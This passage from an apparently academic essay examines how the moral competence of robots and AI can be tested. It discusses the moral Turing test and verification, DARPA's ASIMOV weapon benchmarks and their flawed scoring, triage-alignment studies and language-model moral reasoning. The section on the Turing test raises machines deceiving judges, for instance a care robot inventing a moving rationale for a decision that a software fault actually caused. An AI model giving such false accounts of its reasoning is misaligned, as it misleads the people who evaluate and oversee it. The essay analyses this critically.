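Researchers in the programme can still use these findings to learn which refusals people respect, which questions mislead them and what they expect a robot to do, without deciding whether robots are moral agents. The findings are much less useful for deciding who should be held responsible for a death. Participants in the mine and missile experiments said how much blame the agent deserved, but were not asked to divide the blame among the robot, its makers and the commander who sent it. If people who blame the robot blame its makers less, a robot that seems morally competent could shield the company that built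 it from blame.

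## Can moral competence be tested?

A hospital needs to test a particular robot to find out whether it will behave well at the bedside, because surveys of whom people blame don't measure the robot's behavior. Researchers disagree about what such a test should examine.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral Turing test restricts the conversation to moral questions. Colin Allen and colleagues discussed it in 2000, the year they coined the term artificial moral agent. Its appeal is that nobody has to settle which ethical theory is correct. A Kantian and a utilitarian may disagree about the right answers and still agree that the machine's answers are the sort a person would give.

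A machine could fail this test by behaving too well, since a judge might recognise it by its patience. Allen and colleagues therefore considered a comparative version, in which the judge reads what a person and a machine did and says which acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than the person. This sets the standard at ordinary human conduct, which would be too low for Arkin, who wants robots that behave better than soldiers.

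In 2016 Scheutz and a colleague argued against using the moral Turing test at all. They object that it rests on imitation, even when the judge considers actions as well as words. A machine can pass by deceiving the judge or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning. It may also have to behave worse than it could to seem human.

Suppose Rob, the care robot, gave the patient a painkiller because a software fault made it skip the rule about permission. If a judge asked for its reasons, Rob might produce a moving paragraph about suffering, and the judge could not discover that suffering had played no part in the decision. Or suppose Rob can check a prescription against every known drug interaction in a second. To pass for a human nurse, it would have to fake a slower and less reliable check.

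Scheutz and his colleague propose verification instead. Designers would give the robot a reasoning process that others can inspect, and would show in advance that this process reliably determines what the robot does. The mathematical check that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield ran on a consequence engine is a strict form of verification. An inspector could read the weights in Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum cleaner and work out beforehand that it would warn the person and then leave the broken glass on the floor forever. A judge who tested the machine through conversation might miss this, because the judge might never think to ask about glass.

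Verification can prove that a robot follows its norms, but a robot could pass even if its norms were cruel or if, despite sound reasoning, it misidentified a sickroom as a storeroom from its camera images. The method also requires norms that people can read, which a robot run by a language model does not have. To assess such a robot, or to compare robots built on different principles, people have to observe how the robots behave in many situations.

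### Benchmarks for weapons

DARPA's ASIMOV programme is trying to organise such tests for autonomous weapons. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach, and stressed that the programme builds neither weapons nor the algorithms that control them. The programme is supposed to produce numerical benchmarks of how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready a system is to perform it. T. J. Klausutis, the programme's manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". He hoped the attempt would at least help researchers agree on which questions to ask next.

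The benchmarks are modeled on the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used since the 1970s to grade how mature an invention is. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks for similar levels for autonomy. It compares how they would be used to how an electrician uses the US electrical code, picking the rules that apply to a shed, a house or a factory. DARPA chose lethal weapons as the first case because it regards them as the most demanding.

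The levels cover the Department of Defense's five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors must break each principle down into things that a computer can observe. DARPA limits the exercise to military doctrine, the law of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards "that can be enumerated". That leaves out whatever McDowell and Dancy think no list can capture. DARPA also makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme, and that intent could conflict with the law. The second phase was to include harder cases, such as orders that create dilemmas under the law of war and enemies who use forbidden forms of deception.

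DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves. Coverage is the share of situations that a benchmark can score. A benchmark that can score 800 out of 1,000 has 80 per cent coverage, which was the target for the first year. Repeatability is the share of slightly different versions of one situation that receive the same score. If 30 out of 50 versions do, repeatability is 60 per cent, short of the first year's target of 68. Both targets rise to 95 per cent in the second year. A third measure, compactness, is higher for benchmarks that need fewer inputs.

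These targets would catch a benchmark that gives inconsistent scores, but not one that is consistently wrong. DARPA's formula for repeatability counts how often a benchmark returns "the correct level", but its example counts only how often the scores match. To know the correct level, someone would need an independent way to determine how ethical a weapon's conduct was. DARPA planned for a separate group of advisers on ethics, law and society to review the results, so the final check on the numbers would be human judgement.

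### How a drone gets its score

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that DARPA has funded. It splits the five principles into 43 attributes, the attributes into 121 behaviours, and the behaviours into 135 observables, which are things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. A language model turns a written mission description into simulator settings, and other software generates thousands of variations.

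Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the simulated scene and not on the drone. In the published example of detecting vehicles, the difficulty depends on the time of day, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude. The software rates each factor separately and uses the lowest rating. For a drone flying at 3,000 metres, five hours from noon, in slight fog and even slighter rain, the altitude rates a little over 50, the fog 30 and the rain 20, so the scene's difficulty is 20.

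The rule is cautious, because success in thick fog on a dry day doesn't show that a system can cope with rain. It can also understate an achievement. A drone that spots a truck from 6,000 metres through the thickest fog is credited with a difficulty of only 10 if no rain is falling.

To pass in this example, the drone must detect the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. If the drone passes, its score for the observable is the difficulty, adjusted by up to four points for how far it beat the threshold. If it fails, it gets no score. A behaviour takes the lowest score among the observables that the drone passed, and an attribute takes the lowest score among its behaviours. A separate confidence figure records how much of the test the drone passed.

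Diller and colleagues illustrate this using three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. The first two belong to one behaviour and the third to another, and both behaviours belong to the same attribute.

| | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 80 | Difficulty 50 | Score for the attribute | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Lowest of 30, 80 and 50 = 30 | 3/3 = 100% |
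| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Lowest of 80 and 50 = 50 | 2/3 = 67% |
| Average | | | | (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 | 83% |

The drone failed the easiest item in the second run, yet its score rose from 30 to 50 because the software excludes failed items when it finds the lowest score. A drone that passed every item in every run would finish with a score of 30 and a confidence of 100 per cent, while one that failed the easiest item every time would finish with 50 and 67 per cent, so a buyer who ranked them by score would choose the worse drone.

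Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately at every level. An engineer who reads both the score and the confidence will not be misled, but a commander in a hurry may remember only the score. Their written rule for confidence differs from their example. The rule counts how many of the attribute's behaviours have a score, and in the second run both do, which would give 100 per cent. The example counts observables instead and gives 67 per cent. The example's method is better, because under the written rule a failure could disappear before the results reached the top level.

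### Ethics or eyesight?

Rain, fog and altitude make it harder to see a truck, but not to decide whether anyone ought to bomb it. A truck parked beside a clinic on a clear afternoon may pose a very hard moral question, yet it would count as easy in a table based on weather and altitude. Diller and colleagues also use a five-point scale of "ethical tensions", and their examples have the same bias. Finding an object in an open field on a clear day is at the bottom, and identifying it among clutter on a rainy day is at the top. DARPA had said in its call that it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethically complex attacks, not how well they detect objects.

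Including perception is still worthwhile because a weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will violate the duty of distinction however well it reasons, and commanders need to know in what weather such mistakes become likely. The table for vehicles is only an example, and users can write others. They can also replace the drone's camera with perfect information from the simulator, so that a failure of reasoning cannot be mistaken for a failure of perception.

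Diller and colleagues' own experiment came closer to testing ethics. They tested a small drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports it. They varied the direction of approach, how well the surroundings hid the target, how many civilians were present and how near they were. This produced 215 configurations at 12 levels of difficulty. The drone recognised civilians, enemies and other objects well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets when civilians were close by, even in easy scenes. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

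The drone generally recognised civilians, so its design is a likelier cause of this result than poor perception. Diller and colleagues list three conditions for engaging a target: a confident detection, sightings from several angles and a consistent label from one camera frame to the next. None of them concerns bystanders. Someone who had read the design could have predicted the failure without a simulator, which supports the case for verification. A simulator is more useful for testing whether a weapon's rule about bystanders works in bad conditions, or for testing a weapon whose reasoning is too opaque to read.

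Some of the five principles are also hard to observe in a simulated flight because they are duties of people. "Responsible" requires users to exercise judgement and care, and "equitable" requires organisations to take deliberate steps against bias. A drone's flight path is weak evidence that they have done either. Diller and colleagues admit that their simulator cannot measure whether the off-switch works or whether the machine would withstand tampering. Breaking the principles down into observables also takes a lot of work by people who understand both robots and the mission.

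Users can adjust the tables that define difficulty, which makes the benchmark adaptable. But an arms maker could write its own tables and rate easy scenes as hard, as critics of the programme's contracts would expect. Publishing the tables would at least let outsiders detect this.

### Combining ethical scores

A commander deciding whether to use a weapon may want one answer instead of a page of scores, which requires weighting the scores. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) look for ways to have the simulation calculate the weights. They work at the University of New South Wales, an ASIMOV contractor. They assume that acceptable measures of the ethical attributes already exist, but finding out whether they do is much of ASIMOV's purpose.

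Their invented example concerns an autonomous weapon in two kinds of scenario. In the first, its average score is 15 for force protection, which stands for the military advantage of attacking, and 4 for proportionality. In the second, the scores are 8 and 10. If force protection has a weight of w and proportionality has the rest, the totals are

Scenario 1: 15w + 4(1 − w)

Scenario 2: 8w + 10(1 − w)

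Using the weapon is better in the scenario with the higher total. Akay and colleagues calculate the weights in three ways.

| Basis of the weights | w | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Better scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How each attribute varies | 0.54 | 9.94 | 8.92 | 1 |
| Gap between simulation and expert's estimates | 0.07 | 4.77 | 9.86 | 2 |
| Comparison with the other attributes | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 1 |

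The ranking changes when w falls below 6/13, or about 0.46. The weapon and its behaviour are the same in every row, so the recommendation depends only on the choice of formula.

The formulas are meant to give more weight to attributes that help to tell situations apart. Akay and colleagues give the example of casualties, which should carry less weight if they are high in every scenario. This makes sense for choosing between scenarios, because something equally bad in all of them cannot favour one. But it would be a terrible way to decide whether to use the weapon at all. Their first formula also works against their aim, because it gives the most weight to an attribute that varies equally in both scenarios.

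In the second method, an attribute gains weight when the simulation's figures for it differ from a human expert's estimates. Proportionality received 93 per cent of the weight because the expert's estimates for it were further from the simulation's figures, and it would have received none if they had matched exactly. An expert therefore cannot give proportionality more weight just by considering it important. Akay and colleagues expect the people in charge to build moral importance into the measuring scales beforehand, and they take their results to show that human judgement matters. But they also suggest that a weapon could use the method by itself to work out its own weights before deciding whether to fire.

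### Matching a trusted medic

DARPA's In the Moment programme, which studies hard decisions, measures how closely an algorithm's decisions resemble a trusted person's, rather than whether they are correct. Turek, who managed the programme, told DARPA's news service that the usual ways of evaluating AI require people to agree on the right answers first, and that in difficult triage they do not agree. Researchers instead identify the attributes that guide the trusted person's decisions, such as tolerance of risk or readiness to follow rules, and calculate how closely the algorithm's decisions reflect them. Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm.

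The planned evaluation partly resembles the moral Turing test. Triage professionals would see decisions by an aligned algorithm, an ordinary algorithm and a human without knowing which was which. They would say which decision-maker they would delegate to, so the algorithm would not have to pass for human. DARPA gave the evaluation to CACI, which does not build the algorithms, and this removes one of the conflicts of interest that worry critics of ASIMOV.

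Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published a first set of test cases. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios, each of which tests one of six attributes:

- protocol focus, or keeping to the rules when there are reasons for an exception (3 scenarios)
- fairness, or treating people alike whatever their group or past actions (6)
- risk aversion, or preferring a predictable outcome (8)
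- continuing care, or staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones (12)
- moral desert, or favouring patients who have acted well (12)
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good for the group as a whole (21)

Each possible answer has a label, such as high or low fairness. To align a language model with high fairness, Hu and colleagues describe fairness in the prompt and tell the model to show a high level of it. They collect five answers and count each as a vote for that answer. They then collect five more with the opposite instruction, count these as votes against, and choose the answer with the best balance of votes. Alignment accuracy is the percentage of scenarios in which the chosen answer has the label they wanted.

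| Model | High target, before | High target, after | Low target, before | Low target, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6% | 46.5% | 39.4% | 48.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5% | 80.5% | 45.5% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9% | 75.0% | 45.1% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4% | 83.0% | 50.6% | 86.4% |

Three of the four models followed the instructions much better than chance. They are small and old by 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably do better. The figures weight the six attributes equally, so each of the three protocol scenarios counts seven times as much as each of the 21 utilitarianism scenarios.

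This accuracy measures how closely a model matches what the researchers mean by fairness, not how often it agrees with real medics. Interviews with triage experts helped determine which attributes to include, but the researcher who wrote each scenario assigned its labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them.

A model also earns the same credit for matching a low target as a high one, and low fairness can mean favouring one's friends or people of high status. *ALIGN* (2025) compares an ordinary model with one set to high moral desert. Suppose the second model had to choose between a thief and a less badly injured person who had tried to stop him. It would probably treat the less injured person first, which many doctors would call a serious breach of medical ethics. The choice would still be a success by the programme's measure, because a person with that attribute would do the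 same.

In the case of the wounded Marine, a robot medic aligned with an officer who always keeps to the protocol would probably drive on to the field hospital, while one aligned with an officer who readily makes exceptions might stop. Both robots could be perfectly aligned, so again the score would not show which had acted rightly. An army could use the score to choose a robot that decides as a particular trusted officer would, but this helps only if the army has chosen the right officer.

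In the slides for *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, who leads the evaluation team, and de Visser and colleagues describe the goal as "AI beyond competence, aligned to expert decision makers". But alignment cannot replace competence. A medic who shares an officer's values but cannot recognise internal bleeding is still dangerous. A conventional test could check the medic's ability to recognise bleeding against a correct answer, but not whether the medic shares the officer's values.

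Researchers in a British trial first measured what guided each participant's own decisions, including whether they would treat an injured attacker before a victim or favour someone from a similar military background. Participants then used virtual reality to meet an AI that reproduced the thinking of a lead medic whose priorities matched or clashed with theirs. Such a trial can show whether people prefer to delegate to a machine that resembles them, but not that they are right to do so, since a medic who favours his own side may trust a machine that does the same.

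Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that its aligned systems earned higher trust ratings than ordinary ones in the first phase, but gives no figures. Kitware's later systems use a language model as a judge to rate how strongly each option expresses an attribute, then use simple arithmetic to pick the option whose rating is closest to a target. If the target for fairness is 0.8, for example, an option rated 0.7 beats one rated 0.3. This is easier to inspect than a model that outputs only a decision. It still relies on the model's ratings, so if a rating doesn't reflect that an option favours an officer's friend, the choice will be unfair even though the arithmetic is correct.

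The second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to raise the share of people who prefer to delegate to the aligned system from 60 to 85 per cent. Kitware describes the focus as delegation with no human in the loop. A higher share would be an improvement only if the system deserved the extra trust, so researchers would also have to test whether people refuse to delegate to a system that decides badly.

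### Google DeepMind's benchmarks of the same name

Google DeepMind, an AI company, also has benchmarks called ASIMOV, which are unrelated to DARPA's programme. They test whether the AI models that control robots recognise dangerous or undesirable actions in everyday settings. Some of the questions describe real injuries taken from hospital reports.

Pierre Sermanet and colleagues, who introduced the benchmarks in 2025, also tested "robot constitutions", which are lists of rules in ordinary language that a model reads before it judges an action. With the best constitution, the model's judgements agreed with people's in 84.3 per cent of cases. This constitution, which a computer had generated and amended, did better than rules that people had written. A revised version of the benchmarks later in 2025 added video.

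Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would say that these benchmarks test for a safe robot and not a moral one. Much of the content is about safety, such as whether to put a soft toy on a hot stove, and this is probably the most urgent thing to test in a household robot. An agreement rate of 84.3 per cent would be poor for a machine that makes hundreds of decisions a day, although the result is more than a year old and the questions are harder than most decisions a robot would face in a kitchen. The benchmarks also test mainly what a model judges to be safe, and a robot that correctly judges a pan too hot to hand to a child may still spill it.

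### Language models that have read the answers

The objection that imitation proves little applies strongly to language models, because they have learned from an enormous number of human-written moral arguments. In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives appropriate answers, but it is competent, in their sense, only if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning by reproducing patterns from its training text.

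This sense of competence is stricter than Malle and Scheutz's and resembles the demand that an agent act for the right reasons. But testers can investigate part of it without deciding whether a model has beliefs or desires. They can change one detail of a case and see whether the answer changes when it should. If a woman asks her robot not to tell the nurse that she has skipped a tablet, the answer should depend on whether the tablet is a vitamin or prevents seizures, not on the colour of the box. A model that responded correctly to hundreds of unfamiliar pairs like this would be hard to dismiss as a mimic, though Véliz could still say that it valued nothing.

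Daniel Kilov and colleagues proposed a more detailed test in 2025. They divide moral competence into five dimensions: noticing the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them with moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. They compared six language models with professional philosophers and with people with no training in ethics.

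Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, which used the short, tidy cases common in this research, the models generally did better than the untrained people. In the second, which buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. The likely explanation is that in a tidy case, the relevant facts have already been picked out for the model. Newer models may have closed the gap, but a test made only of tidy cases could not show whether they have.

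Noticing morally relevant facts matters even more for a robot than for a chatbot. A care robot may hear a television, a kettle and a patient who mentions in passing that she feels dizzy, and it has to pick out the remark about dizziness. A written exam supplies the relevant facts, so it probably overstates how well the same model would do inside a robot. A simulator such as REBAR's could test the difference if its scenes contained moral details as well as bad weather.

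The wounded Marine case would make a good test of the fifth dimension because the published version doesn't say how urgent the delivery is. A competent medic would notice that omission first. A model that immediately recommends stopping or driving on has missed it, however eloquently it defends its choice. A better model would radio the field hospital to ask.
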